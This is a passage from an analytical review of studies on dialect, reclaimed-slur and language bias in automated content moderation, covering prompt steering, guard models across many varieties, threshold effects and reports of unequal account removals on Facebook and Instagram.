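Chance and Chang audited moderators without extra guidance on 300 posts containing slurs, then used the same posts to test the effect of adding definitions to the prompt. In the baseline prompt, they asked whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory without defining either term. In the "steered" prompt, they defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging.

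In the steered prompt, Chance and Chang also told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the slur, and to act as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a content moderation assistant. The definitions, the assumption about the author or the new role could therefore have caused any change in a model's answers. ShieldGemma provides a cleaner test because they changed only its policy, to which they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not be steered this way.

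F1, which here measures how well a system identifies reclaimed posts, rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Omni-Moderation's labels remain hard to interpret. The sizes of the gains are unclear because the paper calls ShieldGemma's overall gain of 0.19 the largest of any system, but elsewhere gives a range that reaches 0.27.

When the steered prompt changed one of Gemma 2's labels, the new label was right more often than wrong for all three slurs. Llama 3's and WildChat's changed labels were generally wrong more often than right. Chance and Chang treat 50% as the level expected by chance, but annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a model that switched labels from "derogatory" to "reclaimed" at random would be right about 59% of the time. This higher baseline makes Gemma 2's result less impressive.

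Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the steered prompt, were more accurate overall than a program that always answered "reclaimed".

### Lower scores without better discrimination

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the policy change. Its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Lowering all the scores can raise F1 considerably without making a system better at scoring derogatory posts higher than reclaimed ones.

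To see why, suppose a program ignores the text and passes a random share of the 300 posts, of which about 177 are reclaimed and 123 derogatory. Each pass counts as the answer "reclaimed".

| | Passes 37% of posts | Passes 70% of posts | Passes every post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed posts passed | 65 of 177 | 124 of 177 | 177 of 177 |
| Derogatory posts passed | 45 of 123 | 86 of 123 | 123 of 123 |
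| F1 for "reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The random program matches ShieldGemma's rise in F1 by flagging fewer posts. It learns nothing about slurs and lets through almost twice as many derogatory posts. A program that never flags anything has an even higher F1, 0.74.

Lowering every score by the same amount has the same effect as raising the threshold. If a new policy lowered every score by 0.13, a threshold of 0.5 would flag exactly the same posts as the old policy with a threshold of 0.63.

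ShieldGemma did not behave like the random program, and its scores fell unevenly. Across all three slurs, the average score fell about twice as much for reclaimed uses as for derogatory ones, so the model got somewhat better at telling the two apart. But it hardly improved on the n-word, the slur most relevant to AAE, where scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). A forum using the amended policy would wrongly flag fewer friendly uses of the n-word but would probably miss more racist ones.

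A fairer test would compare the new and old policies at thresholds that flag the same number of posts. If the new policy still passed more reclaimed posts, it would also have to flag more derogatory ones.

The models' explanations also show little sign that the steered prompt improved their understanding. Models given that prompt repeated its vocabulary whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word that appears only in the steered prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory. Without the definitions, models more often pointed to details in the post, such as emoji and hashtags.

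Definitions did help some models with a more detailed reading task. Chance and Chang also asked models to choose among eight ways a slur can be used, such as in a quote, in sarcasm or in a reply to abuse. Definitions of these categories raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 25% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 35% to 40%. But WildChat's accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, worse than random guessing, because it used only three of the categories. For the b-word alone, Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 41% to 23%. Operators therefore need to test a definition on the model and expressions they plan to use it for.

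### Telling the model who wrote the post

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts that included information about the speaker, with and without worked examples. The researchers turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs for LGBTQ people into each, one at a time. Six gender-queer annotators helped judge whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if its author was an outsider. They considered 15.5% of posts harmful from a member of the group and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

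The researchers then gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral three prompts. The first defined harm, the second also identified the author as a member or an outsider, and the third added four worked examples with explanations. Nine of the 11 criteria for harm, including using a slur pejoratively, applied only to outsiders. A model that followed the definition should therefore have become much more lenient after learning that the author was a member.

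The published figures imply that LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged about 70% of members' harmless posts with the plain prompt and slightly more when the prompt identified the author. With worked examples, the rate fell to about 22%. The examples also raised F1 for detecting members' harmful posts to 0.53 for LLaMA 2 and 0.47 for GPT-3.5, the best result for each model, but lowered Mistral's F1 from 0.36 to 0.30.

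The paper's conclusion states that F1 fell by an average of 19.8% when models were told that the author was a member. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results, in which GPT-3.5 improved and the other two models barely changed.

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 responded more when the prompt called the author an outsider. Their F1 scores on those posts rose to 0.81 and 0.82, mostly because they flagged more of them. Most of those posts were harmful, so flagging all of them would have scored about 0.90. As with ShieldGemma, a higher F1 can simply mean that a model has become more lenient or severe.

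F1 can also make a model look much worse than it is. In *Flagged for Being Queer*, a university news article, Cohen (2024) wrote that models were sometimes right less than 24% of the time. The figure appears to be Mistral's F1 of 0.24 on 464 posts whose text clearly showed that the author was a member. Judging by the published recall figures, only about 15 of those posts seem to have been harmful. Mistral flagged about 21 harmless posts and missed about 10 harmful ones, so it was right about 93% of the time. For speakers worried about losing harmless posts, the false positive rate is more informative than F1.

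Context did make the models depend less on particular words. With the plain prompt, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's harm scores, and this share fell as the prompts added more context. For the annotators' judgments, the share was no more than 5%. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the slurs are not specific to AAE, so the results are better evidence of how prompts can fail than of current error rates.

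Newer models seem to consider the speaker more when the wording does not settle a case. Thomas Davidson, who also led the work on the Davidson dataset, ran a conjoint experiment for *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025). In it, 1,854 American adults chose which of two simulated social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy, and OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 judged the same pairs. The posts were images that varied at random in the user's identity, slurs, swearing, topic and number of reactions.

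When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to decide and all three models wrote substantially more reasoning. When two posts were equally offensive, Gemini typically wrote that both broke the policy, then turned to other differences, sometimes including the user's identity. This suggests that Gemini's decisions depend first on the slur and then on the speaker, although written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined an answer.

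Davidson's analysis suggests that a moderator may need less prompting than older models did to consider the speaker, and that long reasoning could help an operator identify cases for human review. Because the analysis concerns effort, it does not show how much a user's identity changed the models' choices or whether any change was justified.

### Can a moderator know who is speaking?

Speaker information is useful only if it is true. The annotators' judgments in the study by Dorn and colleagues show how much can depend on it. If q is the probability that the author belongs to the targeted group, the probability that an average post in their dataset is harmful is:

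P(harmful) = 0.155 × q + 0.824 × (1 − q)

The result is 22% at q = 0.9 and 69% at q = 0.2. The two verdicts are equally likely at about q = 0.48. These figures apply to LGBTQ slurs in a selected set of posts, so a platform could not use them as they stand. But they show that a wrong guess about the author can reverse the decision on a post.

Sometimes a post shows that its author belongs to the group it discusses, for instance when the author writes "some of us." Dorn and colleagues note that membership is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to tell from a short text. A profile may help if the user states an identity there, although the stated identity could be false.

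A dialect estimator is a poor substitute for knowing a user's race, because its scores correlate only weakly with the race users report. A moderator that treated AAE as proof of a Black author would deny the benefit to Black users who write in SAE and give it to racists who imitate the dialect. The platform would also be assigning a race to people who had not disclosed one and using it to decide whether to allow their posts.

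Chance and Chang tell the model to assume that every author belongs to the relevant community, which avoids guessing who does. This suits an experiment whose annotators made the same assumption, but on a real forum it would excuse some outsiders who use a slur as an insult. Even knowing that an author is a member isn't always enough, because members can use slurs to demean one another.

Most ordinary AAE does not raise this problem, so inferring race would add risk for little benefit. For reclaimed slurs, it seems more reasonable to use information a user has volunteered and send unclear cases to a human reviewer. Chance and Chang also suggest human review for categories that depend on context.

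### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations instead of its prompt. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a version for AAE. The researchers compared a model's internal states when it processed AAE and SAE versions of the same text, and averaged the differences to find a direction, v, for each layer of the model. They then added that direction to four selected layers:

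h′ = h + β × w × v

Here h is a layer's original state, w is the weight given to that layer, and β controls the overall strength. The operator does not have to retrain the model but needs access to its internal states, which closed services such as GPT and Gemini do not provide.

Most of the tests measure which dialect a model favors when it continues a text. In the test closest to moderation, six models labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. To limit the effect of poor translations, the researchers looked at tweets that kept the same label after translation into SAE and back into AAE. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets got a different label in their SAE version.

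In a separate test on all the pairs, steering raised agreement between the AAE and SAE labels by 4 to 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B gained the most, rising from 51% to 65%, and no model exceeded 86%. Prompting, with or without examples, was less effective than steering on every measure of bias.

This makes steering worth testing on toxicity, but a model can give the same judgment in both dialects and still be wrong, for example by flagging both versions of a harmless joke. Greater fluency in AAE does not guarantee fairer judgments either, as Hofmann and colleagues found when they tested larger models.

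## Other dialects and language varieties

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns African American English (AAE), and speakers of other varieties may face a different problem. A moderation system can flag more of a dialect's harmless posts, as many classifiers do with AAE. It can also miss more of the abuse in a dialect, or make more mistakes of both kinds. An operator has to know which is happening, because raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets through more abuse.

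### Consistency scores for 60 varieties

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) is the broadest comparison, covering 60 varieties in ten groups, including nine kinds of Arabic, 11 of English and 24 of Finnish. The researchers started with English statements that people had already rated for toxicity. They used software to translate these into the other languages, and dialect-conversion programs, including Multi-VALUE, to produce the English and Finnish dialects. The dialect text is therefore synthetic, except for a set of Bengali sentences that a speaker from Dhaka rephrased aloud.

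Three small language models (Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo) scored each statement from 1 to 5. Faisal and colleagues grouped the scores into three levels and counted an answer as accurate if it matched the level of the human rating. For a language with m dialects, they then calculated:

consistency = 1 − (1/m) × sum of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on the dialect|

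Dialectal consistency averaged 96.2% across the three models, but their agreement with the human ratings, measured as average accuracy over all varieties, was only 49.2%.

Several kinds of failure don't show up in the formula's result, so dialect may matter more than it appears to from the first figure. In this invented example, a system judges 100 harmless and 100 toxic posts in each variety.

| Variety | Harmless posts flagged | Toxic posts missed | Accuracy | Consistency with the standard |
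|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 20 | 20 | 80% | |
| Dialect A | 35 | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Dialect B | 5 | 35 | 80% | 100% |
| Dialect C | 30 | 30 | 70% | 90% |
| Dialect D | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |

Speakers of Dialect A get almost twice as many false positives as speakers of the standard variety, and the system misses far more abuse in Dialect B. Both dialects have perfect consistency because accuracy counts the two kinds of error equally. Dialects C and D have the same consistency even though the system is worse on one and better on the other, because the formula ignores whether a difference is positive or negative.

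A model can also be consistent by doing equally badly on every variety. Aya-23 was 99.0% consistent for Finnish, but only 45.6% accurate on standard Finnish and 42.9% to 45.6% accurate on the dialects. Finnish also strongly influences the overall average, since it accounts for 23 of the 50 comparisons between a dialect and its standard variety.

The low agreement with human raters is also hard to interpret, because the raters judged the original English statements. A poor translation into Kurdish or Sotho could lower a model's accuracy even if the model judged the translated text sensibly.

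The accuracy figures for each dialect are more useful than the consistency scores. Aya-23 and Mistral NeMo were less accurate on all ten English dialects than on standard English. On AAE, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for both models, to 57.1% for Aya-23 and 59.4% for Mistral NeMo. The average fall across the ten dialects was 2.3 points for Aya-23 and 3.9 points for Mistral NeMo. Mistral NeMo did worse on Singaporean English than on AAE. The loss of accuracy on AAE is therefore modest and occurs in other dialects too, but these figures do not show whether the models overestimated or underestimated the toxicity of dialect text.

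Faisal and colleagues also asked the models whether a statement's dialect had affected their judgment. On average, the models' answers indicated some effect for 23% of statements in standard English and 62% in a dialect from the south-eastern United States. This is weak evidence of a real effect, because a model that judges one version of a statement has no information about how it would have judged the other.

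### Other dialects of English

Kim and colleagues measured false positives directly in their audit of image-safety systems, which covered Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English as well as AAE. The filter they retrained on SAE alone showed gaps between dialects, which suggests that AAE was not the only dialect affected. A single explanation may not fit all of these varieties, because Indian English largely keeps SAE grammar but has distinctive vocabulary, while Jamaican English is a creole with its own pronouns and tense markers.

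A much larger test concerns disinformation, a related task in which software classifies claims as real or fake. Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *DIA-HARM*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite texts from nine existing datasets in 50 English dialects, producing about 195,000 samples, and ran 16 detectors on them. For each dialect d, they calculated:

gap(d) = accuracy on SAE − accuracy on dialect d

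Unlike the consistency score, this gap is positive only if a detector does worse on the dialect. Dialect lowered the F1 score of fine-tuned detectors by 1.4% to 3.6% on human-written text, while results for AI-generated text were stable. The F1 score of some language models given no examples fell by up to 27%.

Those losses support the conclusion that detectors are less reliable on dialect, but they do not show whether a detector flagged true claims or missed false ones. Lucas and colleagues raise both possibilities. Results on disinformation are also an imperfect guide to toxicity detection, because a dialect word can sound insulting to an outsider without making a factual claim seem false.

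The synthetic text is another weakness. Lucas and colleagues checked whether the features in each rewritten text belonged to the intended dialect. The average score was only 0.20 for human-written text and 0.10 for AI-generated text. One rule turned "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are". Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from sentences that no speaker would write.

The benchmark also tested detectors on dialects they were not trained on. mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, had an average F1 of 97.2% across 2,450 pairs of training and test dialects, while RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa often failed. Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to multilingual training, but this is doubtful because XLM-RoBERTa is also multilingual.

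### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues report separately how often harmless sentences are flagged and how often hateful ones are missed, although they compare languages rather than dialects. They used HateCheck and its multilingual successor, with test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless sentences were chosen to resemble hate, for example by quoting a hateful remark to criticise it. The hateful ones express contempt for a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

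The researchers tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages. For three of the eleven languages, the table shows the share of harmless sentences each system flagged and the share of hateful ones it missed. The Hindi sentences use Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online does.

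| System | English: flagged | English: missed | Arabic: flagged | Arabic: missed | Hindi: flagged | Hindi: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
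| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

All three guard models flagged harmless text least often in Hindi, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi. An audit that counted only false positives would therefore find that they treated Hindi speakers most leniently. The simplest example of this problem is the word list, whose Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so it never flags a Hindi sentence in Latin letters, whether harmless or hateful.

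Larger guard models were better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine of the languages. In those nine, the average probability of scoring a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic and Hindi, the probability stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. PolyGuard did no better than the large Qwen3Guard in Arabic and Hindi, although its training data included both languages.

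Sabadin and colleagues single out PolyGuard's results in Arabic. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and its miss rate in Arabic was almost three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. They present this as a case where one system both over-flags and under-protects the same language most.

The researchers' own statistics support only half of that claim. Even if a system were equally accurate in every language, some language would have the highest measured error rate by chance. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a gap of 12.6 percentage points between PolyGuard's highest and lowest false-positive rates across languages, and the observed gap was 12.3. PolyGuard clearly flags a lot of harmless Arabic, but the test gives no good evidence that its false-positive rate is worse for Arabic than for other languages. The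 gap in missed hate speech was larger than chance would explain, even with Hindi excluded.

The test sentences also exaggerate how often the systems would flag ordinary posts, because the harmless sentences were all chosen to resemble hate speech. All three guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, not forum posts. The Arabic results do not distinguish between dialects, so they cannot show whether the systems treat Moroccan users worse than Egyptian users.

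The authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Two are officers of Tuteliq AB, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third is a senior advisor. The paper argues that moderation should judge what a message does instead of its wording, an approach that Tuteliq also works on. The authors disclose their interest, did not test any Tuteliq product, and have released their code and the outputs of the systems they tested.

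### Guard models for Taiwan

Some developers have trained moderation systems on local text, which should help if the main problem is unfamiliar usage. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes one for Taiwan. Mandarin differs between regions. For example, the word for "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan often means "wife" elsewhere. People in Taiwan also mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien and write some Hokkien words with characters chosen for their sound.

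Chu and colleagues fine-tuned LlamaGuard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese chatbot prompts and forum questions, about 7% of them unsafe. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 532 safe and 133 unsafe texts. Fine-tuning reduced false positives from 14 to 1 and missed unsafe texts from 58 to 8.

LlamaGuard 3 had therefore mainly been missing abuse. About 69% of the unsafe texts it missed followed a convention of Taiwanese forums in which a writer frames a provocative remark as a casual question. One writer asked how many years it would take for gay people to die out. A model that does not recognize the convention may treat such a question as a request for information.

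The paper's abstract highlights that TWGuard's false positive rate is 94.9% lower than that of Qwen3Guard's stricter setting. That setting wrongly flagged 21 texts, 18 of them on political topics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Here the cause was probably a different standard for political speech rather than a misreading of Taiwanese usage.

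Local data reduced false positives in this test, but the test was easy. The safe texts came from material that Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service had already given low toxicity scores. This screening would have removed many harmless posts that sound rude to an outsider, which are the posts most likely to be wrongly flagged. Even ShieldGemma, which had no special training on Taiwanese text, flagged fewer than 1% of the safe texts. Chu and colleagues also had no separate Taiwanese dataset for a second test.

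### Singlish

Singlish is an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, with words and grammar from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a classifier that a Singapore government technology agency trained on comments from local forums. The comments include "ceca", a slur for Indian nationals that comes from the name of a trade agreement, and "sinkie", a self-deprecating word for Singaporeans. A model trained without these words may miss the slur and has little basis for judging "sinkie".

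Foo and Khoo collected 138,000 comments and had three language models label them. At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments, compared with 56% for OpenAI's moderation service. But only 63% of LionGuard's flags were correct, compared with 74% of OpenAI's. That works out to about 48 false positives for LionGuard and 20 for OpenAI's service per 100 unsafe comments in the test.

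LionGuard, which was trained on local data, caught much more abuse in Singlish than OpenAI's service but produced more than twice as many false positives. The threshold of 0.5 accounts for some of this difference, because that score may represent different levels of severity in the two systems. On a measure that covers every threshold, LionGuard scored 0.819 and OpenAI's service 0.675, so at a higher threshold LionGuard would probably catch as much abuse as OpenAI's service with fewer false positives.

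The labels favour LionGuard in this comparison, since the same three models labelled its training and test data. Foo and Khoo also asked 95 Singlish-speaking crowd-workers to label about 12,000 of the comments, with three people judging each. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe only 52.9% of the time. Where the workers and the language models were each unanimous, the two groups agreed on 94.1% of comments. This supports the models' labels for clear cases but provides little evidence about disputed ones.

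Putting information about Singlish in the prompt did not help every model. Foo and Khoo originally used four models as labellers and gave them all definitions of local slang and worked examples. One of the four, Llama 2, still labelled nearly every comment unsafe, so they dropped it.

Even a classifier that understands Singlish well can flag friendly comments if its definition of harm is broad. LionGuard's "toxic" category covers profanity, so flagging a friendly comment that contains a swear word counts as correct. The labelling rules for *LionGuard 2* (2025) separate insults aimed at people from swearing about a situation, such as "wah knn - today so hot". Such a complaint goes into a category for language that is "not socially accepted", which a forum could choose to allow.

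### Nigerian Pidgin and Arabic dialects

Comparable tests for Nigerian Pidgin are hard to find. Faisal and colleagues tested models on Nigerian English, on which Aya-23 lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy and Mistral NeMo lost 3.2. But Nigerian English is a different variety from Pidgin, which is a creole.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on ten African languages, including three spoken in Nigeria (Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá), but not Pidgin. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1% or less at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. xAI's language model Grok 3 generated roughly equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score about 50%. Guard models that the researchers trained on the new data matched some models up to 30 times their size. This gain in overall performance does not show that local data reduced false positives.

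The available comparison for Arabic dialects again comes from Faisal and colleagues. Mistral NeMo was less accurate on all eight dialects than on Standard Arabic, and its accuracy fell most on Moroccan Arabic, from 57.8% to 51.4%. Aya-23 was slightly more accurate on three of the dialects than on the standard. Since translation software produced all of this text, small differences may reflect translation quality. None of these studies trained a system on Arabic dialect data and measured the change in false positives.

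Such tests are scarce more generally. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026 and found that tools for assessing moderation often miss linguistic variation and culturally specific harm.

The Taiwanese and Singaporean results suggest why the AAE finding may not apply everywhere. Classifiers trained on the older English datasets learned to associate AAE vocabulary with abuse. General-purpose systems had probably seen too little Taiwanese forum slang or Singlish to learn a similar association, and they mostly erred by missing abuse rather than over-flagging. If this explanation is right, over-flagging is most likely where a community uses words that a system has learned to associate with abuse.

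### Drag queens on Twitter

Drag queens' tweets are written in a community's style rather than a regional dialect. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, a significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

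Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute the scores to "mock impoliteness", in which members of a community trade insults as a sign of closeness and as practice in coping with hostility. The insults are ordinary English words that often appear in real abuse in a classifier's training data. As with a reclaimed slur, a reader has to know the speakers' relationship to recognise that they are joking. Dorn and colleagues later found that language models made similar errors when judging harmless uses of slurs by gender-queer writers.

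The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists could reflect two errors, because Perspective may have scored the drag queens too high, the white nationalists too low, or both. A white nationalist can express contempt for a group in polite language, and Sabadin and colleagues' tests show how often automated systems miss that kind of hate. The result shows that Perspective misjudged the drag queens' style, but an account's overall score doesn't show how many of its harmless tweets would exceed a platform's removal threshold.

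## From a biased score to a removed post

A toxicity score affects a post only when a platform acts on it. A platform could, for example, delete posts that score above 0.9, send those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a human reviewer and leave the rest up. Under that rule, using Perspective's 2019 scores, software would have left up "I saw him yesterday" (0.06) but deleted "I saw his ass yesterday" (0.95) before any reviewer read it.

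In mid-2019, Facebook began letting software remove hate speech without first sending it to a reviewer, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). To protect privacy, the company hid the surrounding comments, the accompanying photos and the author's profile from reviewers who did judge such posts, so these reviewers had little more information than a classifier does.

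A post can also reach a reviewer because another user reported it, whatever its score. After a removal, the platform may record a penalty against the account and suspend it after enough penalties. The author may be able to appeal, but appeals correct only the mistakes that somebody contests, and a second reviewer who doesn't know AAE may repeat the first one's error. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system treats the dialect fairly.

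### Ghimire's threshold slider

Ghimire built a web tool to show how a threshold turns a difference in scores into a difference in treatment. It runs toxic-bert, the classifier in his benchmark, on any sentence a visitor types. A slider changes the threshold without changing the score, and the tool displays "toxic" or "not toxic" depending on which side of the threshold the score falls.

The paper's example concerns religion, although the tool also offers dialect pairs such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". The classifier scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim man at 0.90. With the slider at 0.70, the tool labels only the sentence about the Muslim man toxic. At 0.50 it labels both toxic, and at 0.95 it labels neither toxic.

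Ghimire concludes that no threshold is fair. This fits his benchmark, in which AAE tweets had the higher flag rate at every setting except the extremes. He also concludes that the more worrying harm comes from the threshold, a seemingly neutral human policy, but this seems overstated. A person does choose the threshold, and the choice determines how many posts the gap affects, but a shared threshold would treat the two sentences alike if the classifier gave them the same score.

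### What the error rates mean for 100,000 posts

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two groups each publish 100,000 posts, of which 1% are abusive. A classifier catches 80% of the abusive posts from each group, but its false positive rate is 2% for Group A and 4% for Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 800 | 800 |
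| Harmless posts | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29% | 17% |

Most of Group A's flags are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because harmless posts outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1. In Group B, about five in six flags are wrong. If the platform deleted every flagged post, it would remove 5,940 harmless posts along with 1,600 abusive ones.

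Abuse may be even rarer on real platforms. Dwoskin and colleagues report Facebook's estimate that about one in every 1,000 comments people saw was hate speech. At that rate, with the same error rates, the number of wrong flags would hardly change, but only about 4% of Group A's flags and 2% of Group B's would be correct.

Human review can remove many of these errors without narrowing the relative gap between the groups, and it can even widen it. If reviewers clear 70% of the wrong flags in both groups, 594 harmless posts from Group A and 1,188 from Group B are still removed, so Group B loses twice as many. If the reviewers misread Group B's dialect and clear only half of its wrong flags, Group B loses 1,980, more than three times as many as Group A.

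Account penalties can widen the gap further. Suppose the platform deletes flagged posts without review and suspends anyone who has at least three removals within a set period. For a user who publishes 50 harmless posts in that time, with a false positive rate of p and independent errors, the risk of suspension is:

P(suspended) = 1 − [(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁹ + 1,225 × p² × (1 − p)⁴⁸]

The three terms in the brackets are the probabilities of zero, one and two wrong removals. The result is about 8% when p is 2% and 32% when p is 4%, so doubling the false positive rate roughly quadruples the risk of losing the account. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who often writes "his ass" would be flagged repeatedly, while another AAE speaker might never be flagged, so fewer people would be suspended, but each of them more often.

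### Removals reported by Black users

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues looked for unequal removals by surveying 909 American adults, 250 of them Black. They asked whether a platform had taken down the respondents' content or accounts in the past year for reasons the respondents disagreed with.

Sixteen percent of Black participants reported losing an account, compared with 10% of white participants. After adjustment for gender, age, politics and other characteristics, the odds for Black participants were 2.51 times as high, with a 95% range of 1.51 to 4.17. For content removals, the odds were 1.43 times as high, but the range of 0.99 to 2.06 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

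A penalty system like the one above could produce a larger gap for accounts than for posts. The survey could also have hidden a gap in the number of posts removed, because someone who had lost one post and someone who had lost 20 gave the same answer. But the answers don't show that this happened. Platforms also remove accounts over suspected spam, impersonation and security problems, and some participants mentioned these reasons.

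The data are also self-reported, and the researchers could not check them against platform records. They asked only about removals that participants disagreed with, which leaves out removals participants accepted and does not establish that the disputed ones were mistakes. The 16% represents only about 40 people.

The survey also did not measure dialect. In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people who had experienced removals to describe what happened. Of 100 Black participants, 11 described losing content about racial justice or racism, six mentioned swearing, and two mentioned a slur they had used to refer to themselves. One participant said that Facebook had removed an anti-racist post as hateful because it mentioned white people in a "negative" way. Such a post could be in standard English, so correcting how a classifier scores AAE would not necessarily prevent its removal.

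### What Facebook's researchers reportedly found

In July 2020, NBC News reported on an internal Facebook study of proposed rules for the software that disables Instagram accounts for bullying and other violations. According to the NBC article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Ignored Racial Bias Research, Employees Say*, researchers began the study in mid-2019. They found that under the proposed rules, American users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts automatically than those whose activity suggested they were white. NBC's anonymous sources were two current employees and one former employee.

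The headline of a later Business Insider article, *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users* (2020), describes the gap as something that had happened to users, but the figure was for a proposed system. The article says Instagram then introduced a slightly different version and barred staff from studying it for racial bias. The figure therefore doesn't show how large the gap was once the system was running.

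Facebook disputed the finding and called the researchers' method flawed. In The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, Alex Schultz, Facebook's vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored research and said it had set additional standards for analysing bias rigorously and ethically. Outsiders cannot judge this dispute without the method or the data. Inferring race from activity is error-prone, although random misclassification would usually make a real gap look smaller. The study also compared how often accounts were disabled, which, like any flag rate, can include correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

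Dwoskin and colleagues report that Facebook's software proactively detected 65% of identified hate speech in mid-2019 and 95% by December 2020. That measure leaves out hate speech that nobody identified and harmless posts that the software deleted. At the time, the company did not publish the accuracy of its hate-speech algorithms or collect data on whether some groups lost more content than others.

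In November 2021, the company, by then renamed Meta, said it was looking into whether its platforms treat users differently by race (MPR News, *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, 2021). To test for dialect bias, such a study would also have to record the variety of English in the removed posts. The reports from 2019 to 2021 are not conclusive evidence of how today's systems behave, especially where language models have replaced the older classifiers.

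### Software, user reports and reviewers

Even if researchers reliably measured a gap in removals between two groups, they would not know how much of it a classifier had caused. For example, a classifier could treat both groups identically while users report harmless posts from the second group twice as often. If reviewers wrongly remove the same share of those reported posts from each group, the second group loses harmless posts to reports at twice the rate, and retraining the classifier would not help.

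Users' accounts don't reliably show what caused a removal. In Haimson and colleagues' second survey, 68% of the 200 participants who had lost content thought the platform itself had removed it, 22.5% blamed another user acting as a moderator, and 13.5% were unsure. "The platform" could mean software, a paid reviewer or both in turn, and the author of a post usually can't see who reported it.

The reports about Facebook contain evidence of problems at every stage. Tamela Gordon, who ran a private group for about 115 Black women, told Dwoskin and colleagues that members were constantly getting reported and banned. Reviewers had no special training in hate speech. The written policy also treated contempt for white people the same as contempt for Black people, so a reviewer who applied it perfectly could still remove an angry post about racism.

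A change Facebook made in late 2020 isolates part of the software's effect. The company stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Its policy still banned these comments, and users could still report them, but deletions fell by roughly 10,000 a day, according to internal documents. Automation had evidently caused many removals. The documents, as reported, do not include how many of those posts were by Black users or how many were harmless.

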